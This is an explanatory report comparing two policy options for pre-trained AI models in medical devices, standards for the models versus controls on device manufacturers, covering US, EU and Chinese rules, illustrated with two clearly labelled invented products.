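# Pre-trained AI models in medical devices: standards for the model or controls on the device manufacturer

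## How pre-trained models enter medical devices, and the choice this creates

A pre-trained model is an AI model already trained on a large dataset that others can use as it is or adapt to their own task. Medical device manufacturers increasingly build on such models because many lack the data and computing power to train one from scratch. The practice is most common in software that analyzes medical images, and it is spreading to software that talks with patients.

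Under device law, one company, the manufacturer, is responsible for the safety of the finished product, including the parts it did not make. When one of those parts is a pre-trained AI model, the supplier that trained and released it, openly or commercially, generally did not set out to make a medical device. Policy could help manufacturers in two ways. One is to set common requirements for the models, so that a manufacturer can choose one knowing that it is secure and properly tested. The other is to leave the models as they are and give manufacturers guidance on the checks and safeguards to put around them. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, 2025) presents the choice in roughly these terms. Four of its five authors work at Dundalk Institute of Technology in Ireland and the fifth at Brainlab, a medical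 technology company in Munich. Two of them sit on committees that write standards for AI in healthcare.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and online access

Most pre-trained models are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". In pre-training, the supplier runs many examples through the network while a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. ResNet, an image network from 2015, learned to detect edges, shapes and objects from ImageNet, a database of about 14 million images. BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, learned from large bodies of text such as Wikipedia. Foundation models are models large and general enough to serve many tasks.

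Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for one specific task. St John Lynch and colleagues describe the usual method for images: a developer downloads the weights of a ResNet, changes the last few layers to produce the outputs the new task needs, and retrains. Because the network can already recognise basic visual features, the developer needs far fewer labelled scans than for a network trained from scratch. For BERT, Google's researchers suggested that adding one output layer could be enough. But the fine-tuned model also inherits whatever the original absorbed in pre-training, such as, in St John Lynch and colleagues' example, the false claim that an alkaline diet cures cancer.

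A manufacturer can also use a model without holding a copy. The supplier keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an online interface (an API). The device sends a question or an image over the internet, and the supplier's servers send back an answer. The manufacturer influences the model mostly from outside, through written instructions sent with each request and ordinary software that filters inputs and outputs.

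Some suppliers sell a mixture of the two. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model* (2025) describes HOPPR, whose customers use its online interface to fine-tune its chest X-ray foundation model and run the result. HOPPR's first commercial partner, the imaging software company DeepHealth, had a customised classifier working within weeks.

### Two example devices

Two invented products show how differently this can play out.

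The first is a chest X-ray triage tool for emergency departments. It analyzes each X-ray as the machine produces it and moves those showing a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer, a small company, downloaded an open image model that a university group had posted online, fine-tuned it on labelled X-rays from a few partner hospitals, and now runs it on the hospitals' own computers. The weights stay fixed until the company changes them.

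The other is a discharge assistant. A patient who has just gone home after treatment for heart failure types questions into a phone app, such as what to do about a missed tablet or whether swollen ankles matter. The app sends the question and the patient's discharge letter to a commercial language model online and shows the patient the reply. The manufacturer has never seen the model's weights, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

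Under US rules, it would be hard to argue that a chatbot of this kind is only an information service and not a device. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff for an advisory committee, says that software which analyses an individual patient's case and gives that patient treatment recommendations is a device, and that the agency focuses its oversight on such software.

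Products similar to both inventions are already on the market. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), FDA has cleared DeepHealth software that runs on a foundation model and marks four categories of suspected abnormality on chest X-rays. The software helps radiologists find abnormalities rather than reordering a queue, but the engineering problem is much the same. European customers already use the same underlying model in a product that carries the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules, and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. DeepHealth did not say in the announcement who trained the model.

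The device most similar to the discharge assistant is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service", which collects blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice or text, and a separate dose calculation that follows rules set by the patient's clinician. The summary mentions neither a language model nor a supplier of one. Yet the company advertises "patient-facing large language models", and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 press coverage that said UpDoc's technology ran on several commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes device companies through FDA review, was not certain in June that the advertised and cleared products were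 identical. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, treats them as the same app.

UpDoc is the easier of the two cases. If its language model misunderstands a patient, the wrong number may go into a correct formula, which is bad but limited. The discharge assistant's language model, by contrast, writes the advice itself.

### What the supplier knows and what the manufacturer knows

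Judging whether a model is fit for a device takes two kinds of knowledge, and usually no single organisation has both. The supplier knows what was in the training data, how the training ran and what went wrong during it. The manufacturer knows the intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients for which it markets the device.

In the case of the X-ray tool, the university group knows which images it collected and how it filtered them. It doesn't know that a company now uses its model on patients on trolleys, many of whom cannot stand up straight for a proper image. The company knows this about its patients, but it can only ask whether the training data contained similar images, or guess from the model's behaviour.

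FDA staff noted in 2024 that the companies that build applications are usually different from those that build foundation models, and that a manufacturer may struggle to get details of a model's architecture, training method or datasets. They cited the agency's older guidance on off-the-shelf software, under which a manufacturer "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for the device's safe performance. Some suppliers openly leave that responsibility with the manufacturer. St John Lynch and colleagues point to Microsoft's warning that its healthcare models are for research and development, not for clinical use as supplied.

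Even a supplier willing to share everything could not answer some of a manufacturer's questions, because nobody knows the answers. FDA staff also observed that the datasets behind generative models, which produce new text or images, are so large that their developers typically cannot know everything in them. This matters for both policy options, since a disclosure rule can only require people to share information they have.

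### How common the practice is

Nobody has a good count of the devices that contain someone else's model. FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list is not a reliable way to count devices with someone else's model, because FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, which leave out most of what a manufacturer submits. In 2025 the agency promised only to "explore" ways of tagging devices that incorporate foundation models.

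The consultancy Innolitics attempts the tagging from outside in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). As of 1 May 2026, it had found 14 devices that use foundation models, though the evidence was much stronger for some than for others.

| Evidence that the device uses a foundation model | Devices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's summary contains the words "foundation model" | 2 | Two Aidoc tools that flag urgent findings on CT scans |
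| FDA's summary describes a technique typical of foundation models | 4 | Qure.ai's chest X-ray software, Apple's hypertension notifications |
| Innolitics inferred it from press releases, research papers or the product's breadth | 8 | Tempus's heart-rhythm software, Paige's prostate cancer software |

Fourteen devices would be under one per cent of the list, but the count probably includes some devices it shouldn't and misses others. Innolitics itself explains that Paige's cleared product predates Paige's foundation model and runs on an older design. Several of the companies in the table also trained their own models, so they have no outside supplier and no resulting gap in knowledge. Other devices are probably missing because, as Innolitics reports, manufacturers like to describe new designs in old vocabulary. Most AI devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer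 shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and unfamiliar words invite questions. Innolitics advises clients on these filings, so it should know, though it also has an interest in the trend looking large.

A bigger omission is that the count covers only foundation models and leaves out plain pre-trained networks such as ResNet. St John Lynch and colleagues believe that radiology devices typically start from such networks, but their evidence is slight. They cite a pilot study that applied one such network to images of thyroid cells. If they are right, a large share of those 1,230 radiology products already contain pre-trained models. The claim is plausible given how people build image classifiers, but it remains a guess about the products on FDA's list.

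A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI in them, but no generative AI-enabled device. UpDoc is probably not counted as one because of how FDA staff use the term. They have applied "GenAI-enabled device" to products in which the generative model is integral to the output or function. In UpDoc, on Steptoe's account, a fixed algorithm works out the dose while the language model handles the conversation. More ambitious products are on the way. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that its software, which uses a foundation model to draft radiology reports, had received the designation. This brings closer contact with FDA during development and faster review, but does not permit sale.

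In October 2025, St John Lynch and colleagues gathered figures from the manufacturers' side by giving a five-question quiz to 44 audience members at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston. Asked whether they used pre-trained models in device development, 30% said yes, 61% said no and 9% were unsure. Another question asked what a pre-trained model is in device software terms, and 43% chose "an AI component", 14% "an integrated software item" and 34% SOUP (software of unknown provenance). The standard IEC 62304 uses this last term for software that was not developed for the device in question, or whose development records are missing, and attaches particular duties to it.

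St John Lynch and colleagues read the spread of answers as a sign that the industry cannot clearly identify these models and so does not know how to control them. The quiz is too weak to support that conclusion. Its options overlap: a downloaded model is both an AI component and SOUP, so a respondent who chose the first was not necessarily confused. The published shares for that question add up to 97%. With 44 respondents, the 30% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the sample were random, and these respondents were self-selected at a single security event. The researchers call the quiz an early indicator, and they cannot tell whether the people who answered "SOUP" were the ones who used the models. The quiz shows only that some manufacturers are now building on pre-trained models and that a few people in the industry could not say whether they were.

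### The choice, and three meanings of "standardisation"

St John Lynch and colleagues pose the choice in a passage about security and privacy, after discussing model cards. These are short documents in which a supplier states what a model is, how it was trained and tested, and where its limits lie. They observe that few people understand model cards well and that European standards do not require them. They say the field instead needs either "standardisation to ensure models adopted are secure and adequately validated" or "guidance and adequate controls" to protect the device developer. Validation here means evidence that a product meets the needs of its intended use. The first option amounts to a standard for the model, and the second to controls on the manufacturer.

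Whether standards for the model and controls on the device manufacturer are mutually exclusive depends on what "standardisation" means. The word can cover three quite different arrangements.

A standard can set requirements for the supplier, listing what it must test, document and disclose before anyone puts its model in a device. China has had a standard for pre-trained models in medical devices since 2024, and much of the wording that St John Lynch and colleagues adapt from it concerns what "the provider should declare". In the United States, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, has asked FDA to spell out the obligations of foundation model developers, but insists that the quality-system rules for device manufacturers should not apply to those developers. Such requirements also need a supplier that is able to meet them. The commercial supplier behind the discharge assistant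 has lawyers and a compliance department, but the university group behind the X-ray tool may have lost its funding and moved on.

It can also mean a common procedure for manufacturers. Every manufacturer would ask the same questions about any model it considered and record the answers in the same form. The supplier would have no new duties, although it might lose customers if it could not answer the questions.

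It can also mean assessment by a third party, such as a test laboratory or certification body that examines a model once on behalf of all manufacturers who might use it. The closest example St John Lynch and colleagues discuss is a public leaderboard of medical language models on Hugging Face, a website where suppliers share models. They regard its scores as a rough guide at best, because repeated testing can inflate a score and accuracy on one task at one moment is hard to reproduce on another. A certifier's assessment would need to be much more reliable.

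They propose the common procedure. They have written an evaluation checklist for manufacturers and would like an International Electrotechnical Commission committee to publish it as a Technical Report, a guidance document that ranks below a standard. They would like suppliers to provide documentation "where possible". If a supplier does not, the manufacturer should assume the worst case and test accordingly.

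The two options overlap considerably, because a procedure that all manufacturers follow when they qualify a model is both a standard and a manufacturer control. People who favour "standardisation" in this sense and people who favour "guidance and controls" could support the same document. They would disagree about whether the supplier should have to do anything, and whether anyone besides the manufacturer should check the model.

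FDA has since taken up the same problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. It discusses how hard it is for manufacturers and FDA to know how a third party's model works. MedTech Dive reports that, in response to this difficulty, the agency has raised the idea of a voluntary and confidential filing by the supplier. Because the paper concerns generative devices, it would apply to the discharge assistant but not the X-ray tool. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes it as saying that the thing to evaluate is the final device "and not the foundation model standing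 alone".

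## What device law already requires of a manufacturer that adopts a model

Either policy option would add to the duties that manufacturers already have. In both the United States and the European Union, device law affects the supplier of a model mainly through the terms the manufacturer can persuade the supplier to accept.

### The SOUP rules in IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining the software in a medical device. It is voluntary in principle, but a manufacturer that does not follow it will have to justify that decision in detail. FDA recognises the standard for use in submissions. The EU has not formally harmonised it, but the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, regards the current version as the state of the art.

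The amount of work the standard requires depends on the software's safety class. Class A is for software that cannot contribute to an injury, class B for software that could contribute to a minor injury, and class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail and can count only safeguards outside the software. A collapsed lung can kill quickly, so the X-ray tool belongs in class C unless its manufacturer can show that a radiologist would still read every image in time.

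The duties on SOUP are scattered across several chapters of the standard:

| Clause | What the manufacturer must do for each SOUP item | Safety classes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1.2 | Record its title, its maker and a unique identifier, such as a version number | A, B, C |
| 5.3.3 | State the functional and performance requirements it must meet in the device | B, C |
| 5.3.4 | State the hardware and software it needs to run properly | B, C |
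| 7.1.2 and 7.1.3 | Consider whether its failure could lead to harm and, if so, review any fault list its supplier has published for that version | B, C |
| 7.2 | Define measures to control the resulting risks | B, C |
| 6.1 | Plan how to handle its upgrades, fixes and obsolescence | A, B, C |

These numbers come from the current edition, 1.1, which is the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. The standards committee abandoned one attempt at a second edition around the end of 2021. Its next draft, in 2025, drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029. The new edition would extend to health software in general, including fitness apps. Nobody seems to be writing a separate standard to fill the gap. St John Lynch and colleagues found no project on pre-trained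 models for healthcare at the international or European standards bodies, though China has its own standard. For some years yet, manufacturers will therefore be applying SOUP rules that mostly date from 2006, nine years before ResNet.

### Whether model weights count as SOUP

These clauses apply only if a file of weights counts as software. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which issues guidance on device law, defines software as a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. A literal reading excludes the weights, which are just numbers. In an article on transfer learning, the Johner Institute argues against this reading because the result is the same whether it comes from explicit instructions or from instructions combined with learned numbers. It concludes that both the part of the machine learning library that makes the predictions and the unmodified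 part of the model are SOUP.

The conclusion is sensible, but the meaning of "unmodified" is unclear here. If the X-ray company retrains only the last few layers, the rest of the model is clearly SOUP. If it fine-tunes every weight, which is also common, no part of the model is unmodified, even though most of its abilities still come from the university's training. But the model still counts as SOUP, because the company has no records of the pre-training.

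The Johner Institute reports that, in its consulting work, it has seen manufacturers use pre-trained models without addressing the fact and sometimes without validating them, in breach of IEC 62304. It doesn't say how many did so, and it sells help with this problem, but its account is consistent with the uncertainty that St John Lynch and colleagues found in their conference quiz.

### The X-ray tool under the SOUP rules

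The company can easily identify the model by recording its name, the university group that made it and the release number. If the group never numbered its releases, the company can compute a hash of the weights file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. The company then knows exactly which file it has, but not how the file was made.

The company first runs into difficulty when it writes the functional requirements. If the SOUP item were a program that decompresses X-ray files, the company could specify that a given compressed file must yield a given image, then test the program on a few thousand files. But before it is fine-tuned to detect collapsed lungs, the downloaded network only turns an image into a long list of numbers that later layers can learn to use. The company can specify the size of the input image, the length of the list and the processing time, but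 not which numbers would be right. Reading the weights doesn't help, since they are millions of unlabelled numbers too. The Johner Institute likewise observes that manufacturers cannot test a model of this kind in isolation.

The company can test the finished tool, for example by requiring it to flag at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in a set of test images. That is a good requirement, but it applies to the company's product after the company has fine-tuned the model. If the tool falls short, the company cannot tell from the result whether the downloaded model was unsuitable, the fine-tuning was poor or the labels were wrong.

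Manufacturers already put commercial operating systems into devices without reading the source code, and clause 5.3.3 requires only the manufacturer's own statement of what it needs, not the supplier's specification. This weakens the complaint somewhat. But an operating system, unlike the university's model, has documented functions, such as opening a file, and many other users who would notice if a function stopped working.

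The company can readily state what the model needs to run by listing the processor, memory and library version. It should also record how to prepare the images, because mistakes there are easy to miss. X-ray files can store bone as white or as black, and a network trained on one convention will still return an answer when given an image in the other.

The company must next review published faults. Developers of the major machine learning libraries publish bugs by version, which the company can check. The university group has probably published nothing comparable for its weights. If it wrote a model card, the section on known limits is the nearest equivalent. Clause 7.1.3 covers only lists that the supplier has published, so the company can comply by writing "none published" without learning anything about the model's faults. It is also hard to say what such a list should include, because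 a fault is normally a departure from what the software should do, and nobody specified what this model should do. If the model performs badly on patients lying flat, the group could fairly answer that it never promised otherwise.

The company must still control risks. It can plan for the model to miss a collapsed lung without knowing why that might happen. It can keep every image in the queue, so that a miss delays the diagnosis rather than preventing it, and it can limit how long any image waits. But the earlier steps give it very little help in choosing these safeguards.

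The discharge assistant does worse on the same steps that the X-ray tool passes. Its manufacturer has no model file to hash, and the supplier owns the hardware and may use one version name for several sets of weights over time. Both examples support St John Lynch and colleagues, who call pre-trained models "a special kind of SOUP" and object that current standards require no more control over them than over an ordinary development tool.

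### Choosing suppliers and managing risk

ISO 13485 is the international standard for a device company's quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, buys, tests, releases and monitors its products. Clause 7.4, on purchasing, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for choosing suppliers, assess each supplier against them, specify what the purchased product must do and verify what arrives, with more effort where the risk is greater. Where applicable, the manufacturer must also obtain a written agreement that the supplier will notify it of relevant changes before making them. These rules also apply to a free download, because the standard treats any product from outside the manufacturer's own quality system as purchased, whether or not money changes hands.

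The purchasing clause is written for suppliers that respond to the manufacturer. The X-ray company can read the university group's papers and test the model file, but it may find nobody to sign an agreement. That matters less for this product because the company holds its own copy, which no one can alter remotely. The maker of the discharge assistant has a contract and badly needs notice of changes, but a small app company has little leverage over a large model supplier and may have to accept the standard terms.

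Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, judges the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. With an adopted model, likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. Medical knowledge is enough to estimate severity, because a missed collapsed lung is equally dangerous whoever trained the model. To estimate how often the model will miss one, the manufacturer needs to test it on the right patients, and knowing what was in the pre-training data would help it choose them. DIN's *ISO/TS 24971-2* (2026), published in June, gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It helps manufacturers apply their existing duties but gives them no new right to information from a supplier.

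### The US quality system rule and component makers

ISO 13485 has also been the core of US law on quality systems since 2 February 2026, when FDA replaced most of its own regulation with a reference to the standard's 2016 edition. The agency considered the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so manufacturers that complied before should not find the new rule much stricter. Inspectors do seem to be looking at suppliers. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), includes a note that outsourcing and purchasing are among the most frequent findings in inspections under the new rule, along with risk management and complaint handling.

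FDA's quality-system rule applies to makers of finished devices. FDA exempts companies that make only components, which it defines to include software, but encourages them to follow the parts of the rule that suit them. It kept this exemption from the old regulation. The Consumer Technology Association's request that quality-system rules not apply to developers of foundation models would therefore preserve the current arrangement.

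A mandatory model standard in the United States would require a change to this exemption. FDA may be able to narrow it, because the statute defines a device to include its components, which suggests that the exemption was FDA's choice. But the regulation defines a component as something intended for inclusion in a finished device. The university group never intended that, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer's intention would be enough to give FDA authority over the group.

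### Listing software components

Another US duty comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which are roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features open to attack. The discharge assistant is certainly one, and the X-ray tool is too if the hospital computers it runs on can go online. A manufacturer applying to market a cyber device must give FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. It must also submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, and must make updates and patches available.

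The list is useful because when a researcher reports a flaw in a widely used library, every manufacturer with that library on its list knows that it has a problem. This works for the library that runs the X-ray network. It is less clear whether the weights belong on the list, since the statute refers to software components and doesn't mention models, which again raises the question of whether a file of numbers is software. Listing the weights would be easy and sensible, but it wouldn't achieve much on its own because public warnings about a particular set of weights are rare. The language model behind the discharge assistant also runs on someone else's servers, so a manufacturer could argue that it isn't in the device.

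### What FDA asks about pre-trained models

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA's draft guidance on what to include in an application to market a device, contains the agency's most direct questions about adopted models. In the part on model development, FDA asks the manufacturer to explain any pre-trained models it used, name the dataset used for pre-training, and describe how it obtained the model. The draft contains little else specifically about pre-trained models, apart from a remark that attackers could exploit their biases.

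Several of its general recommendations are much harder to follow with an adopted model. FDA wants each model described in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The X-ray company could do that for its fine-tuning, but it could describe the pre-training only if the university group published its method. The agency also wants test data to be independent of training data, and generally from different hospitals. If the group trained its model on a public collection of X-rays, the company needs to know which one, or it may test the tool on images the model was trained on. The maker of the discharge assistant could supply hardly any of this information from its own records.

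It is unclear what a manufacturer should do when it cannot answer. If details about the patients in a dataset are unavailable, the draft lets the manufacturer explain why and justify using the data anyway, but the passage on pre-trained models has no such allowance. A reviewer might accept extra testing instead of an answer, but the manufacturer would have to ask.

The answers matter because FDA sees little else about the choice of supplier at this stage. The agency generally does not assess compliance with the quality system rule when it reviews a 510(k) submission, so it may not see the X-ray company's assessment of the university group until an inspector visits.

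None of this is binding, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and this guidance is still a draft as far as the public record shows. FDA put the final version on the B-list of its fiscal 2026 plan, which is for guidance it will publish if resources permit. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

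### The manufacturer under EU law

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) makes the manufacturer responsible for a device, and defines the manufacturer as whoever makes the device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. Under Article 10, the manufacturer must design the device to meet the regulation's safety and performance requirements, evaluate it clinically, manage its risks and keep technical documentation. It must also run a quality management system that covers the selection and control of suppliers.

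So the X-ray company cannot satisfy a European assessor by saying that the university has the missing information. If the company cannot show that the tool is safe without that information, it is not allowed to put the CE mark on the product.

The regulation lets notified bodies, the organisations that assess all but the lowest-risk devices, audit a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate. Such an audit makes sense for a plant that sterilises implants under contract, but it is hard to imagine for a research group that has no relationship with the manufacturer, or for a cloud company that supplies its language model to thousands of other businesses.

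### The argument that existing rules suffice

Device industry groups think existing rules are enough for monitoring AI devices after they are sold. They made this case after FDA asked, in autumn 2025, how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS reports that the trade association AdvaMed urged the agency "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and to rely on quality management systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) pointed to the ISO 13485 clauses on feedback (8.2.1), complaints (8.2.2), products that fail to meet requirements (8.3) and improvement (8.5). Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

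The two associations had objected to the January 2025 draft guidance on similar grounds. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that MDMA complained that the draft duplicated existing guidance on cybersecurity, software validation and other topics, and that both groups wanted FDA to limit it to deep learning. The American Medical Association urged the agency to finalise it. Guidance limited to deep learning would still cover nearly every model at issue here, because almost all pre-trained models are deep neural networks.

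The industry's argument applies fairly well to adopted models after sale. A complaint that the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung goes through the same procedure whoever trained the network, and the manufacturer can examine the tool's behaviour without the supplier's help. But someone has to notice the miss first. An image that the tool fails to flag keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and a radiologist who reaches it an hour later may not realise that the tool should have flagged it. MedTech Dive reports that the American Hospital Association told FDA that hospitals find it harder to identify flaws in AI systems because the systems are opaque, and that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff for ongoing monitoring. The association wanted FDA to add monitoring requirements for manufacturers.

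MedTech Dive also reports MDMA's view that locked models, which do not change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale, while models that keep learning from new data might. The discharge assistant fits neither description, because its language model may learn nothing from the patients who use it, but the supplier could still replace the model after sale.

The argument is much weaker for the decision to adopt a model. None of the four clauses MDMA cited helps a company judge whether the university's weights are a sound basis for a triage tool. The clauses on purchasing and SOUP do concern that decision, but they work best when a supplier can describe its product and report its faults. FDA had asked the trade groups about performance in use, not about suppliers, so it would be unfair to hold this against them.

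The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices raised the supplier problem and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device manufacturers and foundation model providers. The Chamber supported a new framework that sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warned that one "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

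The present rules can still be defended on the ground that a manufacturer may not sell a device it cannot show to be safe. If the supplier won't provide information, the manufacturer must make up for the gap with testing or choose another model. This position is legally coherent, but in practice every company that downloads the university's model has to repeat the same investigation, and a careless one can write "none published" and proceed.

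## What a standard for pre-trained models contains

China's YY/T 1833.5-2024 is an example of the first policy option, a standard for the model. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), China's device regulator, issued it on 29 September 2024, and it took effect on 15 October 2025. Under the standard, a supplier describes its model in a set of documents and declares how the model performs on a list of quality characteristics. An evaluator then tests whether the declarations are true.

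### Who is supposed to follow it

The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates. It covers any pre-trained model used in an AI medical device, regardless of who trained the model or whether they intended it for medical use.

*YY/T 1833.5-2024 English PDF* (Yan, Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) sets requirements only for the finished model and its documents, not for the supplier's development process. The introduction explains that a pre-trained model is not itself a medical device, that the technology is changing quickly, and that the drafters wanted to avoid limiting innovation. The drafters came from government testing and review bodies, universities, a hospital and several companies, including Huawei and the Chinese subsidiary of Philips.

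The supplier does most of the work that the standard requires, but the manufacturer has a reason to ask for it. Yan and colleagues offer the standard as a basis for choosing and testing a model. A manufacturer can favour suppliers that comply, which may influence a company that sells models to hospitals and device makers but gives a university group that posted its weights for free very little reason to comply.

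Luo, Mao and Meng (2025), in *Interpretation of the Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence Medical Device*, call the standard a milestone that provides "a regulatory framework". That is generous for a voluntary standard, and two of the three helped to draft it. Their practical aim is more modest and plausible. They want manufacturers to put fewer poor or risky models into devices by evaluating models carefully before choosing one.

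### The supplier's documents

St John Lynch and colleagues restate the requirements in English in an appendix to their paper, mixed with their own advice. In their version, the supplier first identifies the model by giving its release number and describing its architecture, meaning how the network's layers fit together. The supplier should explain any changes it made to a public architecture, or give a detailed mathematical or structural description if the design is its own.

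The documents should then state what kinds of training data the supplier used and how much, how it selected and cleaned the data, who labelled them, and how it divided them into training, validation and test sets. For medical data, the documents should also describe how the supplier protected patients' identities and, where relevant, which equipment produced the images.

Hospitals generally use portable X-ray machines for patients who cannot stand, so a list of equipment would give the makers of the X-ray tool a good clue to whether the network was trained on images of patients like those in an emergency department.

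The supplier should also name the source task, which is the task it originally trained the model to do, and report how well the model does it. It should record the main training settings and any data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples. These details can matter in medicine. Photographs are often augmented by flipping them from left to right, since this doesn't change what object they show. But a network trained on flipped chest X-rays may have learned to ignore the difference between left and right, which would make it a poor starting point for a tool that has to report which lung has collapsed.

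Finally, the supplier should say what the model is suitable for, including the types of data and tasks it can handle as supplied and those it can handle after fine-tuning. The supplier should also say how much data the fine-tuning needs and what hardware and software the model requires. Much of this information can go in a model card.

Documentation takes up more of the standard than anything else. Judging by its table of contents, the requirements for describing a model run to about three pages, the quality characteristics to one and the evaluation methods to two. A sample model description in an appendix takes another seven.

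A university group that kept its code could probably fill in the architecture and training settings in a few days. Documenting the history of its data would take longer, especially if the students who assembled it had left. The commercial supplier behind the discharge assistant has better records but more reason to keep them secret.

### The declared characteristics and their tests

The restated standard has nine quality characteristics. For most of them, the evaluator either repeats work the supplier says it has done or runs the model on new data.

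| Characteristic | What the supplier declares | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Trainability | That further training improves the model, with evidence such as a falling error | Repeats the supplier's example training and records the error as it proceeds |
| Architectural scalability | Whether more computing power makes the model train and run more efficiently | Changes the hardware and software and records the effect |
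| Transferability | Expected performance after fine-tuning for medical device tasks | Fine-tunes the model with the supplier's examples and settings, or uses public datasets, and measures the result |
| Efficiency | The computation and storage the model uses, and its accuracy | Runs the model in different configurations and measures all three, plus speed |
| Repeatability | That the same input gives a consistent output | Runs identical test cases and compares the outputs |
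| Robustness | That the model copes with noisy or unusual data | Tests it across the tasks, settings and input formats it is meant for |
| Generalisation | That the model works on data it has not seen | Tests it on data that was not in the training set |
| Adversarial security | Which attacks the model can withstand (encouraged only) | Attacks it with inputs altered to mislead it |
| Privacy | Measures that stop the model from leaking its training data | Reviews the measures |

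The first four mostly concern whether the model will be practical for a manufacturer to work with. Trainability, for instance, matters to the X-ray company because it plans to train the network further, but much less to the makers of the discharge assistant, who use their language model unchanged.

Repeatability is easy to check for the X-ray network, which should produce the same numbers, or numbers within the same range, each time it receives the same image. Language models often vary their wording from one reply to the next, so the requirement for text is that the meaning stays the same. Someone then has to decide whether two pieces of advice about a missed tablet mean the same thing, but the requirement doesn't cover whether the advice is correct.

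To test robustness and generalisation, the evaluator can use several kinds of difficult data. Some tests combine patients from different subgroups to check that the model does not perform markedly worse for one of them. Others use cases that are hard to classify, or images with a lot of natural noise. The evaluator can also include inputs of the wrong kind, such as a hand X-ray among chest X-rays, to see whether the model still gives a diagnosis.

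These tests are sensible and go well beyond what IEC 62304 requires of a manufacturer for SOUP. They also require access to the model itself, which the supplier is supposed to submit for evaluation along with its documents. Anyone can download the X-ray network, but the discharge assistant's supplier would have to hand over weights that it treats as its most valuable property. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to settle for tests that work through the online interface.

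### Declarations instead of pass marks

The requirements, as St John Lynch and colleagues restate them, include no numerical pass mark. The evaluator compares the model with what its supplier declared. Even on the hard-to-classify cases, the model only has to reach the baseline performance its supplier claimed.

Suppose the university group declares that its network, once fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled images, detects 90 of every 100 cases of pneumonia. An evaluator repeats the fine-tuning and gets the same result, so the network meets the transferability requirement. The X-ray company then fine-tunes the same network to find collapsed lungs in patients lying on trolleys, and the network detects 70 of every 100 cases. It still complies, because the group made no claim about collapsed lungs. A second group could declare that its network detects only 60 of every 100 pneumonia cases, and that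 network would comply if it reached 60.

So a cautious supplier can make compliance easier by claiming less. Competition might discourage this, since manufacturers would presumably prefer the network with the higher declared figure. But if two suppliers measure their figures on different images, the comparison means little. A common test set would help, though suppliers could start training their models to do well on it.

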